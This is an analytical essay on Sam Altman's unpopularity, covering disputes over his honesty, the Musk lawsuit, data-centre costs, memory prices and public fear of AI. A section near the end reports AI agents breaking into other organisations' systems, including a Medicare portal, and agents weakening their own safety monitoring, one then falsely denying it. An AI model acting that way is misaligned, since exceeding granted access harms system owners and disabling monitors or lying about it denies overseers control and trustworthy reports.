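In a third incident, OpenAI's leaders discussed a plan to have countries including the United States, China and Russia bid against each other for its most advanced technology. Some employees threatened to quit over it. OpenAI said this was one of many ideas it had considered, and it never carried out the plan. The company disputes the significance of the discussion more than whether it took place.

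The complaints came from a business partner as well as from people who worry about AI safety. Microsoft executives told the reporters that OpenAI had announced a deal with Amazon on the same day that it reaffirmed Microsoft's exclusive rights, and that it could not honour both. Microsoft reportedly considered suing before the companies issued calmer statements. A business partner has its own reasons to complain, but they differ from those of a former director or a rival laboratory. When people with such different interests describe the same behaviour, the whole pattern is harder to attribute to one grudge.

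However, Farrow and Marantz did not use a random sample of sources. People with a grievance are more likely to talk to investigative reporters, and some of Altman's rivals were trying to damage him. Farrow said these rivals had circulated lurid claims about Altman's personal life, in some cases through intermediaries paid by Musk. The reporters investigated the claims for months and found no evidence for them. Some of Altman's bad reputation may therefore come from false stories, which supports his complaint that people have a distorted picture of him.

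Farrow thought Altman often believed what he was saying at the time, and that Altman's explanation, that he wanted to avoid conflict, was probably sincere. He did not conclude that Altman was a villain. If Farrow is right, Altman could deserve less trust without deserving to be called a "bad guy", since someone who tells the safety researchers one thing and the investors another is hard to depend on even if he is sincere.

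### His changing message about danger

More broadly, Marantz concluded that Altman must have been lying in either his earlier warnings about AI or his more recent statements. Altman had recruited people by warning that badly designed AI could kill everyone, and in 2023 he told Congress that the technology could go "quite wrong". Biden administration officials said he had urged them to regulate more heavily. After Donald Trump returned to office in 2025, Altman promoted huge data centre projects alongside Trump, whom he had once compared to Hitler, and his blog posts dwelt on cures for cancer.

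That does not follow, because Altman might have changed his mind after research on AI gave him reasons to worry less. David Remnick, the editor of The New Yorker, raised this possibility in the interview. Marantz answered that Altman had not offered that defence but had instead redefined the problem. Making AI safe used to mean preventing a catastrophe, but Altman had begun to compare it with stopping an app from wasting people's time.

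In October 2026 Altman told Vanity Fair that his statements on cooperation over AI safety had been "unbelievably consistent over the last decade" (Welch, 2026, *Sam Altman Says Elon Musk Is a ‘Bully’*). His calls that autumn for a slower pace and human control resemble what he said in 2015, but they fit less well with much of what he said in between. OpenAI's models had attacked another company over the summer, so he had a good reason to become more worried again. Worry about AI was also more popular by then than it had been a year earlier. His critics accuse him of following his audience, and in this case both the audience and the evidence would have led him to say the same thing.

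### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Greg Brockman of turning a charity he had funded into a business without telling him. He asked the court to remove both men and undo the restructuring. He also wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to give up as much as $180 billion in gains, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. Altman and the other founders answered that Musk had known about their plans all along, according to PBS (2026).

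The trial lasted about three weeks in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026. On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Their role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding, saying there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for it, and dismissed the case, as Michigan Public (2026) reported.

The deciding argument was about whether Musk had sued in time. He had three years from when he knew, or should have known, about the alleged breach. OpenAI pointed out that his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that the for-profit subsidiary dated from 2019. Musk said that the breach was not complete, or that he was unaware of it, until Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023. According to the Daily Journal, the judge had twice declined to settle the question before trial because the two timelines conflicted,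 and she left it to the jury.

Fortune (2026) reported that the jurors did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit mission. Musk did not prove that charge, his main claim, but the court did not reject it either, so Altman won without being cleared of it. The jurors' finding also weakens Musk's story about secrecy, since it implies that he knew or should have known what was going on years before he complained.

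Musk is also a poor witness for the public, because he runs a competing AI company and would have benefited if the court had broken up OpenAI's leadership. The trial was still useful because it put other people under oath. Kolter testified that his safety committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model, and that nobody had pushed back. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the business was the part of OpenAI that ensured safety. Kolter's testimony supports OpenAI's claim that the nonprofit has real control, but Taylor's suggests that this control matters less to the people who exercise it.

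### Does his character matter?

The journalist Kate Aronoff thinks Altman's character distracts from the regulation of his company. In October 2026 she criticised his "some bad things" remark but objected more to the attention it received. Her New Republic article also appeared under the headline *Why Are We Paying So Much Attention to Sam Altman?*, with the complaint that he "gets to dominate the conversation".

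Her point applies to hostile coverage as well as to flattering profiles. If the problem with OpenAI is Altman's dishonesty, the obvious remedy is a more honest chief executive, and the company could otherwise carry on unchanged. In April, *The Hollow Crown of ChatGPT's Head Honcho* (2026), in the socialist magazine Jacobin, similarly argued that the AI industry will demand scale and speed whoever leads it, and that Altman's rise or fall is therefore not the story that matters.

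This puts two of Altman's left-wing critics close to his own explanation. Like him, they think the power of the position matters more than the man who holds it, but they disagree with him on what to do about it. In September, Aronoff had complained in *Trump’s Rabid Refusal to Regulate AI Isn’t Even Good for AI* (2026) about the Trump administration's permissive attitude to the industry, which she considered bad for the companies too.

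Critics reply that character matters most when there are few outside checks. In *Sam Altman, unconstrained by the truth*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of OpenAI, asked readers if they would want Altman alone to decide whether to release a future model that could enable a massive cyberattack or a biological weapon. Marcus said he would not, and called for outside review of such decisions.

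Altman does not quite decide alone. Kolter's committee can halt a release, and OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, when making safety decisions. But the committee's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that it has its own staff. OpenAI has not explained what role, if any, the committee played before the company's models attacked Hugging Face in July, or whether it reviewed the Pentagon contract. OpenAI can face penalties under California's main AI safety law for breaking its published safety framework, but the company writes that framework itself. The coalition considers the version OpenAI published for this law in May 2026 weaker than the company's older voluntary one.

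Checks like these depend heavily on what the people in charge choose to do and how truthfully they report it. In late June, OpenAI's own staff linked suspicious activity to the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack, and advised that the tests did not need to stop. No regulator took part. Altman may not have been involved in that decision, but he leads the organisation whose employees made it.

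Aronoff's objection works well against stories about Altman's feelings, such as his regret about coffee shops and his dislike of being seen as a reckless "caricature", which have no bearing on how anyone should regulate OpenAI. It is weaker against evidence about his honesty, because most AI regulation depends on companies telling the truth about their models. An inspector who can't rely on a company's answers needs the power to demand access to its systems and records. The directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 had more authority over OpenAI than any regulator has today, and their complaint was that he had not been candid with them.

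## The case that people object to the costs they bear

Americans may be angry at Altman for practical reasons. AI companies are using up power, land, water and memory chips that other people need, and Altman has some of the largest building plans in the industry. Nearly all Americans pay for electricity, while few have followed his dispute with his old board. This explanation would hold even if he had never misled anyone and Americans had no general grudge against technology executives.

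### What OpenAI is building

Altman acknowledges the anger. He told TIME in August 2026 that people "hate data centers", adding "right now, at least". ThePrint reported that he also remarked on how sharply the mood had changed.

OpenAI was expanding quickly at the time. In early 2025 it had launched Stargate, an infrastructure project with the Japanese investment company SoftBank, planning to spend as much as $500 billion in the United States. By that September the planned sites totaled nearly 7 gigawatts. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Since then, according to Osmonbekov, OpenAI has added a campus of more than 1 gigawatt in Michigan, a Georgia project with a contract for 3.2 gigawatts and, in the month of the TIME interview, about 8 gigawatts in southern Ohio. The total is roughly 19 gigawatts, although the figures mix power supply with computing capacity.

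The original target was 10 gigawatts of computing capacity by 2029. In April 2026, OpenAI said in *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* that it had already passed this target, but it was counting capacity it had secured, most of which is still unbuilt. Sachin Katti, who oversees the company's computing, told TIME that "we should have bought a lot more".

OpenAI's head of data centres, Chris Malone, left the week before Altman gave the interview. OpenAI said it had "recently reorganized" its infrastructure team, which suggests his departure was an internal matter rather than a response to protests.

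Altman has done a lot to associate himself with data centres. In August 2025 he predicted that OpenAI would spend trillions of dollars on them (Roytburg, 2025, *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*). A year later, as the backlash grew, Tangermann (2026) called him "public enemy number one" in *Data Center Backlash Has Officially Rattled Sam Altman*, though this is a journalist's description rather than a poll result.

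### What opponents object to

In the best-known poll on the subject, Gallup asked Americans from 2 to 18 March 2026 whether they favoured or opposed "the construction of a data center in your area to support artificial intelligence". Jones (2026), in *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, reported that 48% were strongly opposed, 23% somewhat opposed, 20% somewhat in favour and 7% strongly in favour. Gallup's monthly polls usually cover about 1,000 adults, which gives a margin of error (the range around a figure within which the true one probably lies) of about four points.

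People often object to having anything large built near them, but they object more to data centres than to nuclear power plants. In the same survey, 71% opposed a data centre in their area, while 53% opposed a nuclear plant. Gallup has asked about nuclear plants since 2001, and opposition has never exceeded 63%.

In April Gallup asked a separate panel to explain their views in their own words. Half of the opponents mentioned data centres' use of resources, with 18% naming water and 18% energy. About one in five mentioned economic costs such as higher utility bills, and a similar share mentioned traffic, crowding or better uses for the land. Most of the others worried about AI itself.

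Gallup's data only weakly support the narrowest version of this explanation, that Americans are angry because their bills went up. People who worried about the cost and availability of energy were only slightly more likely to oppose a data centre than people who didn't (73% to 65%). The gap was much larger for worry about the environment (78% to 52%). But bills may have become more important since then. *The midterms didn’t stop the AI buildout. They simply repriced it* (Gioino, 2026) cites a poll from just before the November elections in which rising power prices were the main reason for opposition. The results may also differ because the two polls asked about reasons in different ways.

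Another survey helps distinguish anger about data centres from general unease about AI. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* reports that 61% of 1,320 adults interviewed in June and July 2026 opposed new data centres in their area, up from 49% four months earlier. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI stayed at 68%. The centre found that the change was mostly in attitudes to data centres. If people were simply becoming more afraid of AI, their answers on regulation would probably have changed too.

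Osmonbekov also reports that only 8% of opponents live near a data centre. This weakens the argument that noise or lost farmland causes the anger. It weakens the argument about electricity bills less, because a data centre can affect prices hundreds of miles away.

### How a data centre raises other people's bills

An electricity bill mostly covers the power and the network that delivers it. A data centre can raise the cost of either, but it can also make the network cheaper for everyone else.

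Most of a network's costs are fixed. A utility pays for lines and substations, and state regulators let it recover the money from customers along with a profit. Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $1 billion a year and sells 10 million megawatt-hours, so that it has to collect $100 on each one. A data centre then starts buying another 2 million megawatt-hours a year. What happens next depends on whether the network needs upgrades and who pays for them:

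| What happens | Network charge per megawatt-hour for other customers |
|---|---|
| The network has room to spare | $83 |
| Upgrades cost $300 million a year and all customers share them | $108 |
| Upgrades cost the same, but the data centre pays for them | $83 |
| The utility builds the upgrades and the data centre never opens | $130 |

Regulators divide these costs among households, businesses and heavy industry in proceedings called rate cases. If they treat a huge data centre as an ordinary industrial customer, households may pay for equipment that the utility built for the data centre alone. Some states have therefore created a separate category for data centres, with long contracts and minimum payments.

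Regulators find it harder to protect households from the price of power. In much of the country, utilities buy electricity on regional markets, where additional demand raises the price for every buyer. A company that pays for all of its own cables can still raise prices this way unless it also adds enough new generation. American electricity consumption barely rose for 15 years, then grew about 1.7% a year from 2020 to 2025, partly because of data centres, according to government figures that Osmonbekov quotes.

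### Higher bills in Ohio, but not everywhere

Ohio shows how this happens. It belongs to PJM, a grid that covers all or part of 13 states and Washington, D.C., and holds auctions to set what power plants are paid for being available in a future year. In the auction for the year starting in June 2025, the price rose from about $29 to about $270 per megawatt-day. PJM's independent market monitor attributed $9.3 billion of the auction's $14.7 billion total cost to existing and forecast data centres. Pew Research Center's summary of the evidence put the effect on an average Ohio household's bill at about $16 a month.

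That estimate depends on what the price would have been without data centres, which nobody can observe. Old power plants were closing, and PJM had changed how it counted the capacity of those that remained. Still, $16 a month is enough for people to notice.

OpenAI's Ohio campus can't have caused that increase, because OpenAI only signed up for it in August 2026 and expects the first 800 megawatts in 2028. But these auctions are based on forecasts, so planned data centres can raise bills before they use any power. Some may never open, in which case households will have paid for power plants that those data centres never needed. In July 2025 Ohio's utilities commission ordered large new data centres served by the utility AEP Ohio to pay for at least 85% of the power they had asked for, even if they used less. The utility's list of proposed projects then shrank from about 30 gigawatts to 13,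 which suggests that many developers had not been firmly committed to building.

Between 2019 and 2024, average electricity prices tended to rise less in states where demand grew more, according to a study by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle. In North Dakota demand grew by almost 40%, partly because of data centres, while prices fell after adjusting for inflation. This fits the first row of the table, since more customers were sharing the same fixed costs. But most of the study's data come from before the largest AI projects, and a grid can absorb demand this way only until its spare capacity runs out.

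I think the evidence therefore supports a fairly modest claim.

Data centres have raised electricity bills where grids were short of power, so people there have a real grievance even if the average effect nationwide looks harmless.

### How people voted

About 40 localities across the country voted on data centres in the November 2026 election. By the next morning, voters had passed about 28 measures restricting data centres in 25 of them, according to Gioino. Eighteen of those places were in Ohio. Sunbury banned data centres above 25 megawatts by 79% to 21%, after Amazon proposed a $2 billion campus there. In Hubbard, a ban won 76% of the vote, and the mayor said a planned 300-megawatt project was dead.

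Other towns set conditions instead. In Perry, 87% voted to make the largest developers post financial guarantees and meet noise limits if they wanted tax breaks. Grove City voted 55% to 45% to require a public vote on any large project. The towns' results can't be compared directly, but the vote in Perry suggests many people would tolerate a data centre if its owner carried the risk.

Osmonbekov counts at least 48 industry projects, worth $156 billion, that local opposition had already blocked or stalled, and more than 120 proposed moratoriums in 38 states. Republicans joined in too. Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas, paused new grid connections for data centres in August.

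### What OpenAI has promised

OpenAI made its main promise in January 2026, well before the elections. In *Stargate Community*, it committed to pay its own way on energy so that its operations would not raise local electricity prices. In Wisconsin, its partners agreed to cover all of the investment in power infrastructure through a special rate. In Michigan, they planned to use the utility's existing power plants, pay for new battery storage and contribute to the fixed costs of the grid. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says It Will Pay for Energy Upgrades at Stargate Sites* (2026) noted at the time that many details were unclear.

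The Ohio agreement is more specific. OpenAI (2026) says that SB Energy, a SoftBank company, will pay the full cost of the grid upgrades and transmission lines that the campus needs. Converge Digest's *U.S. Government Backs 10 GW AI Campus in Ohio* puts the planned transmission investment at $4.2 billion. SB Energy also plans to build about 9.2 gigawatts of gas-fired generation, which addresses the shortage of power. In *SoftBank and AEP Ohio to redevelop DOE land for energy generation*, the U.S. Department of Energy went further and promised lower electricity costs across the region. Costs could fall if the new plants produce more power than the campus uses, but the plants will do little for people who object to pollution.

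OpenAI values the local benefits that it and SB Energy are offering at more than $160 million. About half of that, $84 million, is credits for OpenAI's own coding tool, at $100 for each eligible student in Ohio, and the other $80 million is for community grants. OpenAI also expects 35,000 construction jobs but only 2,500 permanent ones. Jobs are the main reason supporters of data centres gave Gallup for their support.

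OpenAI has a fairly good answer to objections about water. It says the Ohio campus will recirculate its cooling water and should use about as much water on an ongoing basis as an office building with a similar number of people. Altman has also rejected a claim that each ChatGPT query uses 17 gallons of water, while conceding that AI's total energy use is a legitimate concern, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman defends AI’s resource consumption* (2026). Saving water can increase energy use, though, because air cooling usually takes more electricity than evaporative cooling.

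OpenAI made two further promises in the week of the elections. On 2 November, its *Introducing the Grid Protectors Program* set out plans for future campuses to use less electricity when the grid is under strain. This could save households money, since utilities build much of their capacity for a few very hot or cold days. Three days later, *Setting a new standard for responsible AI infrastructure* announced a National Community Compact, in which OpenAI pledged to pay for its campuses' electricity and grid infrastructure, and to post financial guarantees before major spending begins. The guarantees address the last row of the table, where other customers pay for a data centre that never opens.

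Both promises cover only some campuses. *OpenAI pledges data center power cuts* (Geman, 2026) reports that the power cuts apply to campuses OpenAI "directly develops", and Gioino reports that the compact covers those it "owns and operates". But SB Energy will own and operate the Ohio campus and lease it to OpenAI for 20 years. Read literally, the compact leaves out the largest project OpenAI has announced. The separate Ohio promises cover much of what the compact omits, but a resident would have to read several documents to find out who is responsible for each commitment.

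Altman told a conference on 16 November that the way companies were building data centres and dealing with communities was "not working for people", Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Acknowledges Public Anger Over Data Centers* (2026) reported. He said he had a lot of sympathy for anyone who didn't want one nearby, and added that America is "a giant country" with plenty of space. Moving a data centre to an empty county solves the noise problem, but it doesn't help with electricity prices if the county is on the same grid.

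### Dearer phones and computers

AI companies also compete with the public for DRAM. In October 2025, OpenAI signed letters of intent with Samsung and SK Hynix, the South Korean companies that make most of the world's supply. The deals were reportedly for up to 900,000 wafers a month (wafers are the silicon discs from which manufacturers cut chips). That was about 40% of world capacity, which industry estimates at the time put at about 2.25 million wafers a month.

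OpenAI had not bought 40% of the world's memory. A letter of intent normally sets out what companies hope to agree, without obliging anyone to buy. The 900,000 wafers were also a target for expanded production, so comparing them with the capacity of 2025 factories is misleading. The announcement may still have raised prices, if other buyers rushed to secure supplies before OpenAI could take them.

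Memory prices did rise enormously. DRAM revenue reached nearly $200 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 369% more than a year earlier, while shipments grew by only about 4%, according to Counterpoint figures in TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. This implies that the average price was about four and a half times as high as a year earlier. Part of the increase reflects a shift towards the more expensive memory that AI chips use, so the price of an ordinary laptop module may not have risen as much.

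Consumers quickly noticed the rise in memory prices. The 16-gigabyte version of the Raspberry Pi 5, a small computer popular with hobbyists and schools, cost $120 in November 2025 and $205 by February 2026, and its maker blamed the price of memory. Li (2026) reported in *Memory prices defy cooling hopes as AI demand drives fresh 3Q26 hikes* that the increases had begun to weaken consumer demand by July, but that suppliers were still signalling further rises of around 30%. In October, 蘇 (2026) reported from Taiwan in *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲* that phone production was falling as memory became more expensive, and that manufacturers kept moving capacity from phones to servers because servers were more profitable.

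The research firm TrendForce expected contract memory prices to rise another 10–15% in the fourth quarter, driven by AI servers, according to Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026). Its forecasts for 2027, in EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026), show smaller increases each quarter, which together would leave prices 8% to 31% higher at the end of 2027 than a year earlier. Counterpoint expected prices to stabilise around the middle of the year, but laptops would still be expensive.

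Analysts mostly attribute the rise to AI demand as a whole. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that memory will make up 47% of the large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027, when total spending is due to grow by another 50%. If so, their spending on memory would more than double in 2027 while their spending on everything else fell by about 9%. AI companies also have to pay the high prices that their demand causes, but they can afford to outbid a phone company.

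The manufacturers are partly responsible too. They continued to restrict shipments in the autumn, and industry sources expected the leading manufacturers' supply to shrink by 30–50% over the following two or three quarters (Han, 2026, *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*).

None of these estimates isolates OpenAI's share, but its budget allows a rough check. The $50 billion it planned to spend on computing in all of 2026 is about a quarter of what the world paid for DRAM in the third quarter alone. Even if OpenAI had spent the whole budget on memory, it would have been a minor buyer. The budget somewhat understates its influence, because partners such as Oracle buy equipment up front and OpenAI pays them back over years, but a 40% share of the market is still very unlikely.

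### How much of the blame belongs to Altman

OpenAI's share of the data centres is also smaller than its publicity suggests. The company cites a projection that American data centre capacity will exceed 100 gigawatts by 2030. All of its announced plans would total less than a fifth of that, and the Ohio campus won't be complete until 2032. In Sunbury, residents were voting on a campus that Amazon had proposed. In Trenton, another Ohio town, 80% voted for a ban while Amazon was already building there.

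If costs were the main reason for Altman's image, the heads of Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta should have a similar problem, since their companies build data centres on a comparable scale. Altman can, however, attract blame for things other companies did because he is the best-known executive in the field, and he spent years announcing enormous numbers.

Higher memory prices might make Altman unpopular everywhere, but they can't explain why his reputation would be especially bad in the United States. DRAM trades on a world market, so a student in Indore pays more for a phone for the same reason as a student in Ohio, and probably out of a smaller income. Electricity bills and local building projects are better explanations, because the United States has far more AI data centres than most other countries.

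Costs may also make doubts about Altman's honesty more damaging. A household can't tell from its bill how much of an increase came from data centres, let alone from OpenAI's, so it has to rely on what others say. OpenAI has promised to publish an annual report on the Ohio project's energy and water use. Residents who already distrust Altman will want someone other than OpenAI to check the figures.

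## The case that people fear the technology and his way of speaking about it

People already pay higher electricity bills, but many of their fears about AI concern the future, such as losing their jobs or AI escaping human control. Altman builds AI and has often said publicly that both could happen. Americans could dislike him for that even if he had never misled anyone. He can seem sinister for warning that his product might end the world while he keeps building it, even if he is only being candid.

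### What he has said about jobs and extinction

Altman made his gloomiest remarks years ago. He described the worst case as "lights-out for all of us" and half-jokingly predicted that AI would probably end the world but produce great companies first (Fortune, 2023). In May 2023 he signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

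He has spoken more carefully since then, but he still sounds almost as gloomy. In September 2026 he told Axios (2026) that the next generation of models would be "sobering for everybody". He has also said that no laboratory has solved alignment, the problem of making AI systems act in line with human values, and that a one-in-ten chance of AI killing people this decade would be too high. Sunil reported that he insisted OpenAI had not taken such a risk and would not.

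Altman told a Federal Reserve conference in July 2025 that AI would eliminate some kinds of work entirely, and gave customer support as an example. According to Fortune (2025), he also discussed automation with the comedian Theo Von that month and agreed with almost all of Von's doubts about AI.

In 2026 OpenAI tried to sound more reassuring, saying in a note called "Built to benefit everyone" that it did not want a future in which everything is automated. But the same note listed an automated AI researcher among the company's main goals, and TechRadar reported that OpenAI expected AI systems to do a significant portion of its research by March 2028. An accountant who learns this may still worry about her own job.

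So far the fear is larger than the measured damage. TechSpot's *Sam Altman says the world should accept some "bad things" happening* (2026) puts "mass job losses" first in a list of harms that AI has already caused. That claim is premature, at least for the United States, where the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found no widespread displacement of workers in August 2026. They did find that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. A new graduate therefore has more reason to worry than a 50-year-old in the same field, although the 50-year-old may be thinking about the next ten years.

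### The Politico interview

Altman was answering a question about a competitor when he made his remark about "some bad things". In an interview that Politico published on 4 October 2026, the reporter Brendan Bordelon asked how Altman's view of new AI rules differed from that of Anthropic and Dario Amodei. Three weeks earlier Altman had endorsed Amodei's call for the industry to slow down, so it was reasonable to ask what they still disagreed about.

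Altman was describing a disagreement about regulation when he said, "I think there's a lot of daylight." In the longer version that TechSpot quotes, he contrasted OpenAI with "some of the stricter AI safety people", then said that the world should accept some bad things for the benefits of AI and for "people having the agency". He said OpenAI's "lighter touch" approach meant accepting that these would happen "as society figures out the resilience".

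Altman wanted people to "accept risks that we understand" but not "the really catastrophic risk" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the ‘bad things’*). His example of a catastrophe was "a serious loss of control to AI" (Forster, 2026, *AI Boss Makes Terrifying Proclamation*). He added that restricting access too severely could also go "horribly wrong", because it would deny people the benefits and any control over their future.

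The comparison was a little unfair to Anthropic. Altman said he would not give up wide access for a promise of no hacks and no scams, but Anthropic had not proposed that. *Sam Altman tells Politico the world “should accept some harm from AI”* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic's spokesperson told Politico its proposed rules would apply only to frontier models, the most advanced AI systems. Amodei wants a regulator similar to the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. The regulator could require companies to test their models, and could block or reverse a release. It would leave most uses of AI alone, and many scams would still happen.

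OpenAI's position is also less relaxed than the interview suggested. In August it backed a California law that requires AI companies to publish safety frameworks and report any loss of control of a model. It asked the state to go further and cover the monitoring of models during development, Quiroz-Gutierrez reported.

### What the headlines left out

Many people saw the remark without the limit he put on it. Tangermann's Futurism article, *Sam Altman Says the World Is Going to Have to Suffer* (2026), began by saying that Altman "isn't afraid to throw humanity under the bus". Its headline and subheading mentioned only the harm he would accept, as did the headline and summary of Common Dreams' *'Freaking Insane': Sam Altman Sparks Horror* (2026). Stanciuc's headline put "should accept some harm from AI" in quotation marks, although she quotes him as saying "some bad things".

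Senator Bernie Sanders shared a video of the remark the next day. The News International's *US politician slams Sam Altman over 'accept some bad things happening' remark* (2026) quotes the sentence from the video only as far as "this technology", leaving out both the catastrophes Altman ruled out and his second reason, people's agency.

The articles were fairer than their headlines. Quiroz-Gutierrez, Forster, Sunil and Stanciuc all reported that he rejected catastrophic risks. TechSpot did too, but only after a long list of harms. Someone who read to the end would have understood his position, though presumably far more people saw only a headline or a clip.

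Altman can fairly complain about this, but the full quotation would not have satisfied his better critics, who objected to the harms he was willing to accept.

### The people who were not asked

Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, made the best objection. Sunil reported that he said "no dice" to the idea that "a handful of tech oligarchs" should decide on safety for everyone else. That objection holds even if Altman's motives are pure. Gary Marcus was ruder and guessed at those motives, summarising Altman's message as "suck it up, so you can make us rich and powerful".

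Altman argued that people will do "orders of magnitude" more good than bad with AI. Even if he is right, an AI tool could save 10,000 people $200 each and also help a criminal take $20,000 from one retiree. The total benefit would be $2 million, a hundred times her loss, but that wouldn't return her money, and she may never have used the tool. A large total benefit doesn't show that she should bear the loss, or that Altman is the right person to accept it for her.

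Governments often impose risks on people by allowing chemical plants and airports, and some people who live nearby suffer for it. But voters can remove the officials who allowed a plant, and its owner usually has to pay for the damage if it leaks. AI companies face less control by voters and less liability for damage. Congress had not passed a law dealing with AI when Altman spoke, and OpenAI had backed the Illinois bill that would have limited its liability for some serious harms.

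Altman once held a position close to that of his critics. In 2023 he, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* that people around the world should "democratically decide on the bounds and defaults for AI systems", but admitted that they did not yet know how to design a process for this. Two years later, the television host Tucker Carlson asked Altman who made the moral decisions about ChatGPT's behaviour. Altman said that he and the board had the final word, after advice from philosophers and ethicists, and that "the person you should hold accountable is me" (Fortune, 2025). It was decent of him to accept responsibility, but the public has no obvious way to hold him accountable.

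His best reply is that strict rules also affect people nobody consulted. If the government restricts access to AI, a patient who might have found the right diagnosis with it loses out, and she didn't choose that either. This is true, and it means no policy can have everyone's consent. But it supports letting a legislature weigh the two groups' interests against each other, and Altman was arguing for lighter regulation.

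The objection also crossed party lines. Sanders is on the left, and DeSantis is a Republican whose concern about AI put him at odds with President Trump, as Creative Loafing Tampa's *DeSantis blasts Sam Altman for saying world should accept 'some bad things'* (2026) noted. The week before the interview appeared, Florida had already asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without safeguards approved by a third party.

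### The agents that got into other people's systems

Until 2026, it was mostly researchers and novelists who discussed losing control of AI. That year it became a news story, largely because of incidents involving OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The best known was the attack on Hugging Face in July, but another involved something more familiar to most people.

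In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The delay is probably the most damaging part, because people who hear that an AI system got into a health portal will want to know whether their own records were in it, and a government that doesn't know about the breach can't tell them.

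By mid-October, OpenAI had published accounts of 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). This openness gave its critics much of their material, and a company that kept quiet might have had a better reputation for a while.

On 20 October OpenAI described two more recent cases, in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said the behaviour could be "benign" over-persistence, ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). An agent working very hard to finish a task may remove whatever is in its way, including a monitor, without aiming to escape supervision. But OpenAI also said it had no satisfying explanation.

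That admission is awkward for Altman because, sixteen days earlier, Politico had published his view that the world should accept risks "that we understand". By its own account, OpenAI did not understand this one. The agents had not fully escaped human control, since OpenAI found out what they had done. But companies rely on monitoring to discover such behavior, so weaker monitoring makes the next case harder to catch.

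In September Anthropic disclosed four incidents of its own, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. Fear of runaway agents therefore applies to the leading laboratories generally. It hurts Altman's reputation more mainly because OpenAI's cases received so much attention.

### Bad messaging or bad news

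Altman told David Senra in August that people in his field had frightened the public with talk of extinction and job losses. Nikola Jurkovic, an AI safety researcher, replied that the communication problem comes from the danger itself. If he is right, better wording won't help much, because an accurate description of a dangerous product will still frighten people.

OpenAI could tell a nervous public that advanced AI is safe, but Altman himself says that nobody has solved alignment. It could instead say that AI is dangerous and that OpenAI is building it anyway, which is roughly what people have already heard. Better wording could make either message more pleasant, but it would not make the first one true or the second one comforting.

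Altman's example of bad messaging was builders who announce a 25% chance of destroying the world. That figure is the top of the range that *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview* (Shontell, 2026) gives for Amodei, 10% to 25%. The article puts Elon Musk's estimate at 10% to 20%. If they believe those numbers, keeping them private would make interviews calmer but hide something the public has a right to know. Altman also complained that these builders race ahead regardless, which criticizes what they do as well as how they talk.

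Some evidence supports him. In September a researcher left Anthropic and warned on X that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". Shontell compared the public reaction to February 2020, when people began to take Covid seriously. Words clearly made a difference that week. But the warning followed a summer in which AI agents had attacked other companies' systems, and people might have ignored the same post a year earlier, as they had ignored many like it. The post and the attacks came too close together for anyone to say how much of the alarm each caused.

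Altman's argument is stronger on jobs than on loss of control. Most American workers have not lost a job to AI, so those who expect to must have got the idea partly from predictions, including some by people who sell AI. Some of those predictions have already failed, and Altman concedes that he expected faster disruption. On loss of control, Jurkovic's argument is stronger. OpenAI's agents broke into other people's systems, and the company published many of the details. The public could find that alarming regardless of how executives talked about AI.

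Even where bad messaging did cause the fear, Altman can't easily blame others for it, because he signed the extinction statement and predicted that whole categories of work would disappear. It also isn't clear why frightening talk would hurt him in particular, since Amodei is at least as well known for it.

### The proposal to limit superintelligence

A company can also respond to fear by changing what it plans to build. On 30 November 2026, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT's release, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argued that keeping people in control of the future is a reason both to continue building AI and to limit it.

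*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes the proposal's two principles. The first is to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, with limits that can loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. The second is to require companies to show that their safeguards are good enough before they pass each threshold. The proposal says OpenAI "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up human control.

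To measure capability, OpenAI suggests perplexity, which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed a week earlier. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, at each point, gives a probability to every word (or piece of a word) that could come next. If the words that actually came next had probabilities p₁ to p_N, then:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

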